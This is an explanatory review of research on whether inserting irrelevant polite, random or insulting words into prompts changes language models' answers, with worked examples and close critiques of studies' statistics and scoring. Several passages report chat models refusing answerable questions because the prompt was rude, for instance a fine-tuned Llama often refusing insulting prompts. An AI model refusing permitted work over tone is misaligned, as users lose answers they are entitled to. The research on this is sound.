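# Do Irrelevant Words in a Prompt Destabilise a Language Model's Reasoning? Random, Polite and Toxic Insertions as a Test

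## What irrelevant words in a prompt are meant to test

A large language model is a program that replies to a prompt by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its reply can depend on features of the prompt that are irrelevant to the question, such as punctuation, layout, tone and stray words. Researchers study this dependence because users phrase the same request in many ways. It also bears on the harder issue of whether a model reaches correct answers by working through the content of a question or by matching familiar surface features.

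A short arithmetic problem shows the changes at issue.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Clean | A baker packs 6 boxes with 4 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? |
| Random word | A baker packs 6 boxes with 4 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? banana |
| Polite word | A baker packs 6 boxes with 4 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? please |
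| Insult | A baker packs 6 boxes with 4 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? idiot |
| Rude throughout | Listen, you useless machine. Some baker packs 6 boxes with 4 rolls each and sells 9. Tell me how many are left, if you can even count. |

The answer is 15 in every version. Adding "banana", "please" or "idiot" is an insertion, which leaves the original question intact. "Banana" is a random word, unrelated to the problem and neutral in tone. The rude version is a tone rewrite, which changes the whole prompt. It therefore also differs from the clean version in length, vocabulary and sentence structure, any of which could change the model's answer. Adding a single word leaves fewer possible explanations for a different answer. For that reason, *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) bases its main experiment on lists of polite, random and insulting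 words.

### The invariance test

If a change to a question leaves its correct answer the same, a model's answer should stay the same too. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, called a check for this an invariance test. They adapted it from software engineering, where testers check how a program's output responds to a change in the input even when they do not know the correct output. One of their tests added random web addresses and user handles to tweets about airlines, and three commercial sentiment analysis systems failed it in 9.6% to 24.8% of cases.

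The test supports a conclusion only when the model's answer changes. If adding "banana" to the prompt changes the answer, the answer depended on something besides the content of the question. If the answer stays the same, the model may have worked through the problem, but it may equally have memorised the answer, and a model that answered 15 to every question would also pass.

Most studies of irrelevant words use a looser version of the invariance test, comparing accuracy with and without the added words. This comparison can miss flips, which are questions that a model answers correctly under one wording and wrongly under another, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If an insertion turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right in a set of a hundred questions, accuracy stays the same even though the model has failed the invariance test on twenty of them.

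### When an addition is not quite irrelevant

Whether a word is irrelevant depends on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues also appended sentences such as "You are lame." to the airline tweets, where the addition should matter because the task was to judge sentiment. They therefore used a directional expectation test, which requires the output to move in a stated direction or at least not in the opposite one. In this case, the predicted sentiment must not become more positive, and one commercial system failed 34.6% of the time. Adding the same insult to the baker problem does not change the correct answer, which is still 15. But the insult still has a social meaning, and a model trained for conversation might respond to it with an apology or a refusal. A program that looks only for "15" would count either response as an error, although neither is a failure of arithmetic.

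A stray noun raises a different difficulty. H. P. Grice's Cooperative Principle, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps to explain how hearers work out what a speaker implies without stating. Someone who assumes a speaker is cooperative will look for the point of a remark that seems to have none. They might wonder whether the rolls are banana rolls, or whether "banana" is a code word or was left over from a careless paste. A person would probably ignore the word and answer 15, but looking for relevance is a sensible habit, and a model trained on human writing could plausibly have picked up something like it.

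Text that looks irrelevant can even help. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a study of how context distracts models, Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. Its top continuations included "love" and "football", as if the sentence were about the language of love. When the sentence followed a statement that the primary language in Russia is Russian, they shifted to "Spanish". The added statement indicated that the sentence called for the name of a language, though it did not contain the answer. With truly irrelevant or random context, the paper reports a small but statistically significant fall in the score of the correct word in all but one of the models tested.

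The position of an inserted word also matters. "Banana" is separate from the problem if it comes after the question mark, but in the middle it can change the meaning or break the grammar. "A baker packs 6 banana boxes" is grammatical but describes a different sort of box, while "How banana many rolls" is ungrammatical, so the added difficulty comes partly from damaged syntax. Misspellings carry a greater risk, because a slip in a numeral changes the problem. If 6 boxes becomes 60, the right answer is 231, and a model that still replies 15 is wrong. Researchers therefore need to check altered questions before using them. For *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of altered prompts, three experts examined 35 pairs of original and altered questions for each source benchmark and each type of change, and judged whether the alteration had changed or removed information needed for the original answer.

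Rewording is the hardest change to test cleanly, because it can alter what a question means. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model replace words in test questions with synonyms, and separately had it rearrange sentences while keeping the words. Across 23 models, the synonyms lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge by an average of 7.72 percentage points, and the rearrangements lowered it by 1.64. But in the paper's own example, the synonyms turn "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Abraham Maslow's theory, into "Ladder of necessities", which is not an established term. Some of the 7.72-point drop may therefore reflect damage to the questions. Synonyms also don't always have the larger effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), where the model's job was to label text, restructured clauses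 shifted the labels by 8.38 to 28.10 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while synonyms produced a shift of 3.23 points that was not statistically significant. The same paper points out that people also give different answers to survey questions that mean the same thing, so a model that fails to answer consistently is not necessarily unable to reason.

### Tokens, decoding and answer formats

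A model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Kostić and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that two nearly identical strings can split into quite different tokens. A typo can affect the answer through token fragmentation, in which a misspelt word splits into unusual pieces. This mostly doesn't happen with an ordinary word such as "banana".

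Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

T is the temperature. Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, and a higher T spreads the draws more widely. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and is written as T = 0 by convention. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation.

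An inserted word enters the calculation for every token that follows, so small changes in the probabilities are expected. Their effect on the answer depends on the decoding method. Suppose that on the clean baker problem a model gives "15" a probability of 0.41 and "24", the number of rolls before the sale, a probability of 0.39. If an insertion swaps these probabilities, the model is wrong every time under greedy decoding. Under sampling at T = 1, the same insertion lowers the rate of correct answers from 41% to 39%, which few experiments could detect. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but it turns a small shift between nearly tied answers into a complete reversal, and the output doesn't show that they were nearly tied.

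The length of the reply matters just as much. A one-token answer is cut off after a single token, so the model must produce "15" with no written working. A free-form answer has ordinary length, so the model can write "6 × 4 = 24, and 24 − 9 = 15" before giving the result. Shimgekar and colleagues used greedy one-token answers in their main experiment. When they repeated it with free-form answers, the inserted words had smaller effects, most of which were not statistically significant.

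Many studies use a second language model to judge free-form answers, which could introduce errors of its own. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) offers some reassurance, because its judge model agreed closely with human markers, who supplied 10,800 labels covering answers to 12 prompt templates.

Reports of a fall in accuracy also need to state whether the fall is absolute or relative. In the single-word study, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, answered 24.4% of questions correctly without an insertion and 15.7% with a random word inserted. That is a fall of 8.7 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms. Shimgekar and colleagues report relative changes, which make the same loss in points look larger in weaker models. For a model that started at 80%, a fall of 8.7 points would be a relative fall of 11%.

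Five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, recur in this research. ARC-Easy contains elementary science questions. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from the humanities to the sciences, and MMLU-Pro is its harder successor. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences. Shimgekar and colleagues describe their selection from MMLU and ARC-Easy as open-ended questions with one-token answers. Without options to choose from, a lucky guess is far less likely, so their scores are not comparable with ordinary multiple-choice results.

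### Early work on distraction and formatting

Two papers from 2023 shaped the field. In one of them, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences, such as a statement of somebody's shoe size, one at a time to 100 problems from GSM8K. They varied the sentence's topic, the overlap between the people in it and those in the problem, and the size of its number. The full dataset, GSM-IC, holds 58,052 altered problems, of which they tested 4,000. Prompted to write out its steps and using greedy decoding, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the clean problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. A common error was using the irrelevant number in the calculation.

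Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems the model solved no matter which sentence was added. That share was 6% with the step-by-step prompt and 18% with the best of the basic prompting methods they compared. This criterion is strict, because the 4,000 tested problems amount to about forty variants of each original. Even a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each variant would solve all forty only 13% of the time.

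The fall from 95.0% may also partly reflect how the problems were chosen. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, which raises the clean score, and some of those correct answers might have been lost with any rewording. Comparing the altered problems with each other avoids this issue. Accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic, which is more like inserting "banana", and 63.1% when it was on topic, so the content of the distraction made a difference.

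Much of the lost accuracy was recoverable. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the majority answer from 20 sampled solutions raised it to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 samples was correct for 99.7% of the problems. The model could evidently solve nearly every problem, but it did so less reliably when distracted. Shi and colleagues mention psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and some adults solve problems less accurately. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later ran a more tightly controlled test of the same kind in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* and found that distractors affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic within them.

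An irrelevant sentence adds information to a prompt, but accuracy can change even when only the formatting does. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting features of prompts, namely colons, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they measured the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. Over ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. For GPT-3.5, over 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. In one task, sorting passages into four types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. A model that had merely lost track of the passage and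 guessed evenly among the four labels should score about 25%, so 4.3% suggests that one format systematically pulled the model towards wrong labels.

A spread is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy, and it grows as researchers try more formats, so it cannot be compared with the average loss from an inserted word. Part of the spread also came from the scoring method. When Sclar and colleagues required the reply to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. The share was 11% when they instead checked whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability among the valid ones. Both papers tested models that are now several generations old, so their figures are out of date, but the problems of method they exposed remain.

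### Three questions for the evidence

Inserting irrelevant words tests whether they affect a model's scores beyond noise. Under sampling, two runs of the same prompt give somewhat different scores. The noise floor is the difference that repeated sampling produces between two conditions when the wording has no effect. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) estimated this floor and subtracted it before attributing any instability to the meaningless text they placed ahead of their questions.

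Toxic insertions are meant to test whether a word's tone adds to the effect of inserting it. An insult is also an extra word, so a comparison with the clean question can't separate the effect of hostility from the effect of adding any word. It is better to compare "idiot" with a neutral word, such as "banana", in the same position.

A wrong answer to a prompt containing irrelevant words may not be a failure of reasoning. Surface sensitivity is a change in a model's answers caused by wording that leaves the task unchanged. A capability limit is failure on a task under every fair wording, answer format and scoring method. A model that misses the baker problem only when "banana" is inserted and it must reply in one token is showing surface sensitivity under a restrictive answer format. If it also misses the problem without the inserted word and with ample space for working, deleting the word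 will not fix the failure.

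## Experiments that add one polite, random or toxic word

In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), Salinas and Fred Morstatter of the University of Southern California added phrases such as "Thank you" and "Howdy!", as well as extra spaces, to prompts. They found that such small variations could significantly change a model's predictions, according to USC Viterbi's article on the paper, *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (2024). Most of the tasks asked the model to choose from a fixed list, for example whether a tweet was sarcastic, but one set of school mathematics problems asked for a number.

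The most direct experiment on whether the tone of an added word matters is in *Toxic HallucinAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a version of the paper introduced above as *Prompt PerturbAItions*.

### One word at the end of a question

The researchers compiled five lists of 100 words each. They sorted the words with the Perspective API, a service from Jigsaw and Google that scores how toxic a text is likely to seem, from 0 to 1.

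| List | Toxicity score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0 to 0.05 | please, kindly, thanks |
| Random | 0 to 0.25 | banana, quantum, giraffe |
| Mildly toxic | 0.25 to 0.50 | annoying, silly, lame |
| Moderately toxic | 0.50 to 0.80 | idiot, moron, awful |
| Highly toxic | above 0.80 | strong profanities |

The experiments added a single word to the end of each question and compared the results with those for the unmodified question. The questions came from ARC-Easy, GSM8K and MMLU. The seven models include two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. The other five are open models with 1.2 to 8 billion parameters: Google's Gemma-2-2B, two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's LLaMA models. Each model had to reply with a single token.

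The paper reports 1,500 questions per benchmark, but its test statistics imply 300. For each comparison, Shimgekar and colleagues report Cohen's d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and t, which equals d × √n in a paired comparison of n questions. For GPT-5-nano on ARC-Easy with a random word, d is −0.1441 and t is −2.50, so n is (2.50 / 0.1441)², or about 300. The results therefore appear to cover 900 questions in all.

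The experiments also paired each question with fewer than the 100 words on each list. The accuracies on each benchmark are multiples of 1/600, which suggests two answers per question for each list, presumably with two different words. With all 100 words, each list would have produced 30,000 answers per benchmark, and accuracies could have fallen between those multiples.

It is unclear whether the two words changed from question to question. If they did, 300 questions would sample the whole list, but if they didn't, the random condition would test only two words. All the paper's examples of internal model features that respond to random words are features for "banana" or "quantum", which fits the use of the same two words throughout but doesn't prove it. The significance tests treat questions as the sample, so they support conclusions about other questions but not about other words.

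Decoding may also have differed between models. According to the main text, all models used greedy decoding, but the appendix specifies it only for the open models and lists default settings for the commercial ones. The clean scores fit the appendix. GPT-5-nano's 94.83% on GSM8K corresponds to 569 correct answers out of 600. Each of the 300 questions was asked twice, so an odd total means that the model answered at least one question correctly one time and incorrectly the other, even though the prompt was identical. The clean totals for the open models are all even, as greedy decoding would produce.

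### Random words lowered average accuracy in every model

The figures below average the three benchmarks, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Model | Clean | Random word | Change in points | Relative change | Highly toxic word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7% | 60.3% | −4.4 | −6.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1% | 45.9% | −13.2 | −22.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4% | 15.7% | −8.7 | −35.7% | 15.6% |
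| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0% | 19.5% | −6.5 | −25.0% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9% | 30.4% | −3.4 | −10.2% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11.1% | 10.0% | −1.1 | −10.0% | 11.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 28.7% | 25.1% | −3.6 | −12.6% | 26.1% |

Pooling the paper's statistics for the separate benchmarks shows that random words caused a statistically significant fall in accuracy in six models, but not in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The paper also has a summary table for five of the models, which must come from a different set of results because Gemini's clean score there is 45.5%, while its average across the benchmark tables is 59.1%. Random words also lowered accuracy for all five models in that table.

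Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that smaller open models degrade more than larger commercial ones. This is broadly true of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with GPT-5-nano. But Gemini, a commercial model, lost the most percentage points, and GPT-5-nano lost more points than three of the five open models. Much of the commercial models' apparent advantage comes from the paper's use of relative change.

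Polite words had smaller and less consistent effects. In the five-model summary, they lowered accuracy by 2.1% in relative terms for GPT-5-nano, 3.1% for Gemini, 6.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 16.6% for Gemma-2-2B, and raised it by 11.6% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the fuller tables, only two of the seven models, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, changed significantly on ARC-Easy, and both became less accurate.

The only significant improvement from politeness on GSM8K shows how relative figures can mislead. LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy rose by 81% in relative terms, but only from 2.7% to 4.8%, or from 16 to 29 correct answers out of 600.

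### Toxicity or any extra word

The authors interpret toxicity as adding to an existing sensitivity to stray words, and some of their results suggest this. In GPT-5-nano, Gemini, Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA-3-8B, average accuracy falls steadily as the inserted words go from mildly to moderately to highly toxic. If the order of the three lists were random, about one model in seven would show this pattern, so four is more than expected. However, all the models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent evidence.

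The differences between toxicity levels are sometimes small. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell by 2.7% in relative terms with mildly toxic words and by 4.2% with highly toxic ones, a difference of 17 answers out of 1,800. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mildly toxic words lowered accuracy the most of the three toxic lists. LLaMA-3.2-1B improved slightly as toxicity rose.

The random words are the more serious problem for this interpretation. They did more harm than the highly toxic words in six of the seven models, and about the same amount in Gemma-2-2B. If hostility were the main cause, an insult should do more harm than "banana" in the same position. The paper's significance tests compare each list only with the clean question, not toxic words with random ones.

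The lists also differ in more than tone. People often type "please" after a question, and some type "idiot", but hardly anyone types "giraffe". An insult added to a prompt is easy to read as a remark to the model, while a random noun has no obvious reading. This could explain why random words did more harm than profanities. Testing it would require neutral words that fit naturally at the end of a message, such as "today" or "thx", and insults matched with them for length and frequency.

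Shimgekar and colleagues also fitted a regression, which estimates the contribution of several factors at once. It predicts accuracy from which language model was used, the toxicity score of the added word, the length of the question and the rarity of the correct answer, and it allows for differences in difficulty between questions. The coefficient for toxicity is −0.01 on all three benchmarks and is statistically significant. If the score enters the regression on its original scale, raising toxicity from 0 to the maximum of 1 lowers accuracy by one percentage point, much less than the average loss of 5.9 points from random words, which have low toxicity scores. The coefficients are −0.04 to −0.05 for question length and −0.41 to −0.49 for answer rarity, but they can't be compared directly with the toxicity coefficient unless all three factors are on the same scale.

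In the open models, higher toxicity also went with higher entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), where the sum runs over all tokens i.

The coefficient is between 0.16 and 0.19. A model with higher entropy is less certain of its next token, so toxic words may push some answers closer to a tie. But the regression has no separate term for whether a word was added, so it can't distinguish uncertainty caused by a toxic word from uncertainty caused by adding any word.

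These coefficients also seem to conflict with the benchmark tables, which is another reason not to rely on them. The regression places GPT-5-nano 18 percentage points above the reference model on ARC-Easy. The reference model appears to be Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only one of the five models without its own coefficient. But in the tables, Qwen2.5-1.5B scores slightly higher than GPT-5-nano on the clean questions, at 39.0% against 36.7%. The regression was probably fitted to different results from those in the tables.

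### Word position and refusals

A separate test placed toxic words at the end, in the middle or at the start of the question. The table gives the relative change in accuracy for highly toxic words.

| Model | End | Middle | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −4.2% | −0.7% | −0.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −20.5% | −1.8% | −7.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −36.1% | −16.4% | −9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −15.2% | −14.7% | −2.1% |
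| Qwen2.5-7B | −9.0% | −11.0% | −20.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | +6.5% | −19.8% | +18.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | −8.9% | −11.0% | −8.7% |

In both commercial models and in Gemma-2-2B, the same kind of word reduced accuracy far more at the end, immediately before the answer, than elsewhere. Words in other positions barely affected GPT-5-nano. Qwen2.5-7B, however, lost the most accuracy when the word came first. LLaMA-3.2-1B became more accurate with a profanity at either end of the question and less accurate with one in the middle.

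These figures allow only rough comparisons between positions. Some of the percentages for the middle and start can't be derived from the main experiment's clean scores, so the researchers seem to have tested the positions in separate runs. They report this test only for toxic words, so we don't know whether a random word like "banana" would do less harm at the start of a question. Random words are the more interesting case because they had the larger effect at the end.

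Refusals explain little of the lost accuracy. The highest refusal rate was 2.1%, for Gemini on MMLU, and the open models almost never refused. The researchers don't break these rates down by word list, but Gemini refused only 0.1% of the time on GSM8K, too rarely to explain its large losses there. Refusals are hard to recognise in one-token replies, though, because a reply that begins with "I" might have continued as a refusal, an apology or a correct answer.

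### Losses on the three benchmarks

The benchmarks gave very different results. On MMLU, random words significantly lowered accuracy in all seven models, by 4.0 to 12.5 points. On ARC-Easy, four of the seven falls were significant. On GSM8K, which tests multi-step arithmetic, only Gemini's accuracy fell significantly. The paper's title and discussion nevertheless treat the results as evidence about factual reliability and reasoning together.

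| Model | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, random word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 10.7% | 11.8% |

The other six models scored slightly higher with a random word, though none of the gains was statistically significant. Four of the open models solved fewer than 11% of the clean problems. They had little accuracy to lose, so their results can't show whether a stray word disrupts multi-step arithmetic.

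GPT-5-nano was the only model both accurate on clean GSM8K problems and stable when the word was added. Most of its loss came from MMLU, where accuracy fell from 62.7% to 51.8%. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell less, but still significantly, from 36.7% to 33.5%. The evidence that random words impair this model therefore comes mostly from short questions on academic subjects.

Gemini shows the reverse. Nearly three quarters of its average loss came from GSM8K, where its accuracy was 85.2% with polite words, 82.2% with mildly toxic ones, 75.3% with moderately toxic ones and 50.2% with highly toxic ones. This benchmark accounts for most of the apparent decline in Gemini's accuracy as the words become more toxic. But random words lowered its GSM8K accuracy to 53.0%, nearly as low as highly toxic words did, so a gradual response to hostility can't fully explain the pattern.

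Hidden reasoning may explain the gap between the commercial and open models, and how any model could solve 95% of multi-step problems in a single token. GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash can both generate hidden reasoning before their visible reply, and on default settings they may well have done so, although the paper doesn't discuss it. If they did, the one-token limit left the open models no room for working, while the commercial models may have had plenty and only had to keep the final answer short.

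### What a one-token answer can measure

Suppose the baker problem ends with "How many rolls are left? banana" and the next token is taken as the model's entire answer. A model trained only to continue text could naturally follow "banana" with a full stop, a new line, the plural ending "s" or another stray word, all of which count as wrong answers. Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B may be such models, because their names lack the "Instruct" label that marks versions trained to follow instructions. The problem is smaller in chat models, where a marker usually separates the user's message from the reply.

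One-token scoring can also mark a chat model wrong when the added word has changed only how the reply begins, not the arithmetic. Suppose that on the clean problem the model gives "15" a probability of 0.40 and "The" a probability of 0.35, and that adding "banana" changes these to 0.34 and 0.37. Under greedy decoding the reply is now "The", which might have been the beginning of "The baker has 15 rolls left." The scoring program checks only the first token, so it marks this reply wrong, just as it would if the added word had made the model leave out the sale and reply "24".

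Arithmetic questions face an additional restriction. Shimgekar and colleagues kept only MMLU and ARC-Easy questions whose correct answer is a single token, but for GSM8K they required only a valid integer. Some tokenizers split numbers into separate digits, so a model that uses one can't write "15" in one token even if it has calculated the answer correctly. This is probably part of the reason the open models score very low on GSM8K, and it is unrelated to the inserted words.

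One-token answers are useful for testing whether an added word changes the model's immediate response, and they remove the variation of long written solutions. Such a change is a form of surface sensitivity, and it could matter in software that relies on one-word labels. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning, because the format prevents most of the models from reasoning.

### Questions that may have lost their answer options

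ARC-Easy and MMLU are normally multiple-choice tests, and some of their questions make little sense without the choices. One ARC-Easy question in the paper describes a scientist writing about the regrowth of a forest after a fire and asks which title would be best for the scientist's article, but the paper shows the question without any titles to choose from. Many titles would be suitable, and few would be a single token long, so the stored answer may be the letter of an option. An MMLU question in the paper, which asks what day of the week it will be 10^(10^10) days after a Wednesday, can be answered without options.

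The scores suggest that the forest question is not an isolated case. GPT-5-nano should find elementary science easy, yet it answered only 36.7% of the clean ARC-Easy questions correctly. Gemma-2-2B, a far weaker model on the other two benchmarks, scored 39.7%. Six of the seven models scored between 36% and 40%. Such different models probably had similarly low scores because the correct answer to many of the questions couldn't be determined from the prompt. This is an inference from the scores and the printed examples, because the paper doesn't include the full prompts.

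If the answer options were missing, questions that no model can answer without them would not contribute to the fall in accuracy, since the answers were already wrong. The fall would come from partly specified questions, where the expected answer is only slightly more likely than other reasonable replies. Adding "quantum" could easily move one of those replies into first place. That would still be surface sensitivity, but it would be weak evidence of how the model handles a well-posed question. A rerun with the original options restored would be an easy way to settle this.

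### The same test with free-form answers

Shimgekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with free-form answers. Random words now had a statistically significant effect in only two of the seven models.

| Model | Clean | Random word | Change in points | Relative change | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 76.2% | 74.6% | −1.6 | −2.1% | no |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.4% | 77.7% | −1.7 | −2.2% | yes |
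| Gemma-2-2B | 13.3% | 11.1% | −2.3 | −17.1% | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.8% | 30.4% | −0.3 | −1.1% | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 34.3% | −3.9 | −10.2% | yes |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 18.0% | 17.8% | −0.2 | −0.9% | no |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 39.1% | 38.3% | −0.8 | −2.0% | no |

When the models could answer freely, the average loss across all seven shrank from 5.9 percentage points to 1.5, and Gemini's shrank from 13.2 to 1.7. GSM8K supplied a third of the questions, so a repeat of Gemini's 29-point fall there would alone have lowered its average by almost 10 points. Most of that fall must therefore have disappeared, unless Gemini improved by an implausible amount on the other benchmarks.

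The evidence that toxicity lowers accuracy also weakens. Highly toxic words lowered accuracy more than random words did in three models, but less in four. Only two models became steadily less accurate as the words went from mildly to highly toxic.

Across all five lists and seven models, 4 of the 35 comparisons were statistically significant. At the usual threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about two. With a stricter threshold that allows for 35 tests, only the effect of random words on Qwen2.5-7B remains significant. This result is odd because the model's relative loss was the same 10.2% under both answer formats, so room for working evidently did not reduce the loss. Examining the model's answers closely would be more informative than calculating another average.

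Random words may still reduce accuracy, despite the rerun's results. Accuracy fell in all seven models, which would be unusual if the true effects were zero, though this agreement is weaker evidence because the models shared questions and possibly inserted words. The individual estimates are also imprecise. For GPT-5-nano, the reported t of −1.89 implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 0.1. That interval includes a loss of 2 or 3 points, but not the 4.4-point loss in the main experiment.

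Free-form scoring may introduce errors when extracting the final answer, since Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on clean prompts was 13.3% when it could write out a response and 24.4% when it was limited to one token. Even so, the free-form rerun is closer to how people use these models, so it should carry more weight than the one-token results in any claim about reasoning.

### Replications and newer models

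No one appears to have published a direct replication of the single-word experiment. The nearest independent evidence on single words comes from Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, who suppressed words already in the prompt instead of adding new ones. A language model stores a key vector and a value vector for each token of the prompt, and uses them through attention when it processes later tokens. The researchers set both vectors to zero for one word and had the model write its solution again. The word stayed in the text but could no longer contribute directly to the solution.

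Suppressing one randomly selected word had little effect on GSM8K accuracy, which rose from 72.3% to 73.5% in Qwen-3.5-4B and fell from 86.5% to 84.2% in Gemma-3-12B. When Jiang and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to the unaltered prompts, scores had standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.3 points, so changes of this size are hard to distinguish from noise. Like the free-form rerun, these results suggest that one arbitrary word seldom changes average accuracy much when a model writes out its reasoning.

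Suppressing the word with the greatest measured influence on the solution lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy to 44.2%, most likely because that word was often a number the calculation needed. Suppressing the most influential word that the model itself judged unimportant raised accuracy to 81.2%. These words were mainly connectives, pronouns and other small words. The improvement suggests that words without much meaning can affect a written solution, although the instructions for judging importance told the model that common function words are almost always filler. The authors also caution that such a gain doesn't prove a word was irrelevant.

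Distractions related to the task are much more damaging, and hidden or written reasoning may not protect against them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that a misleading detail that left the correct answer unchanged lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the models reasoned by default. A model can plausibly build a detail about the economic problem into its solution, but not a word like "banana", which may be why room to work through the problem removes most of that word's effect.

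None of the seven models in the single-word experiment was a leading model in 2026, and Shimgekar and colleagues leave larger frontier models to future work. Two other studies from that year tested related insertions, but neither isolates the effect of a single unrelated word. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* compares filler phrases with misspellings. Zhang and colleagues placed 10,000 tokens of meaningless text before each question and collected 20 answers per condition from commercial models. A direct test on current models would need to try many different words on each question, leave the answer options intact, include free-form answers and compare every insult with a neutral word.

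## Experiments that rewrite the tone of the whole prompt

Rewriting a prompt's tone can change its directness and implied expectations as well as its length and vocabulary. A polite version might be "Could you tell me how many rolls are left?", which turns a command into a question and leaves room to decline. A rude version might be an order that implies the reader will get the answer wrong.

Tone also carries information about the user, so a change in the style of the reply can be reasonable even though the correct answer stays the same. Experiments on tone therefore need to score correctness separately from style.

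Few researchers reword the question itself, because that could change its meaning. Most change only the instructions around it or put a polite or rude sentence in front. Adding a sentence in front is a long insertion, although the papers usually describe the results as rewritten questions.

### Eight levels of politeness in three languages

For *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all three languages, plus one open model for each. The English test used 5,700 MMLU questions. The table shows accuracy and what each instruction told the model about giving reasons.

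| Politeness | Rule on giving reasons | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most polite) | not needed | 60.0% | 75.8% | 55.1% |
| 7 | not needed | 58.3% | 78.7% | 55.3% |
| 6 | not needed | 58.0% | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| 5 | answer without reasons | 58.1% | 78.2% | 50.8% |
| 4 | forbidden | 57.9% | 79.1% | 51.7% |
| 3 | forbidden | 59.4% | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| 2 | forbidden | 57.1% | 76.6% | 51.3% |
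| 1 (rudest) | forbidden, with a threat | 51.9% | 76.5% | 28.4% |

The rudest prompt, level 1, called the model a "scum bag" and hinted at consequences if it gave reasons. Llama-2-70B's MMLU score fell 23 points between levels 2 and 1, but its base version, which had no fine-tuning for conversation, lost only 3. Yin and colleagues conclude that this sensitivity comes mainly from fine-tuning. Refusals are a likely cause of the drop, since the fine-tuned Llama often refused the rudest prompts in a separate test of judging whether sentences were positive or negative. Yin and colleagues don't count refusals on MMLU, but a model that refused nearly half the questions and answered the rest as well as before would score about 28%.

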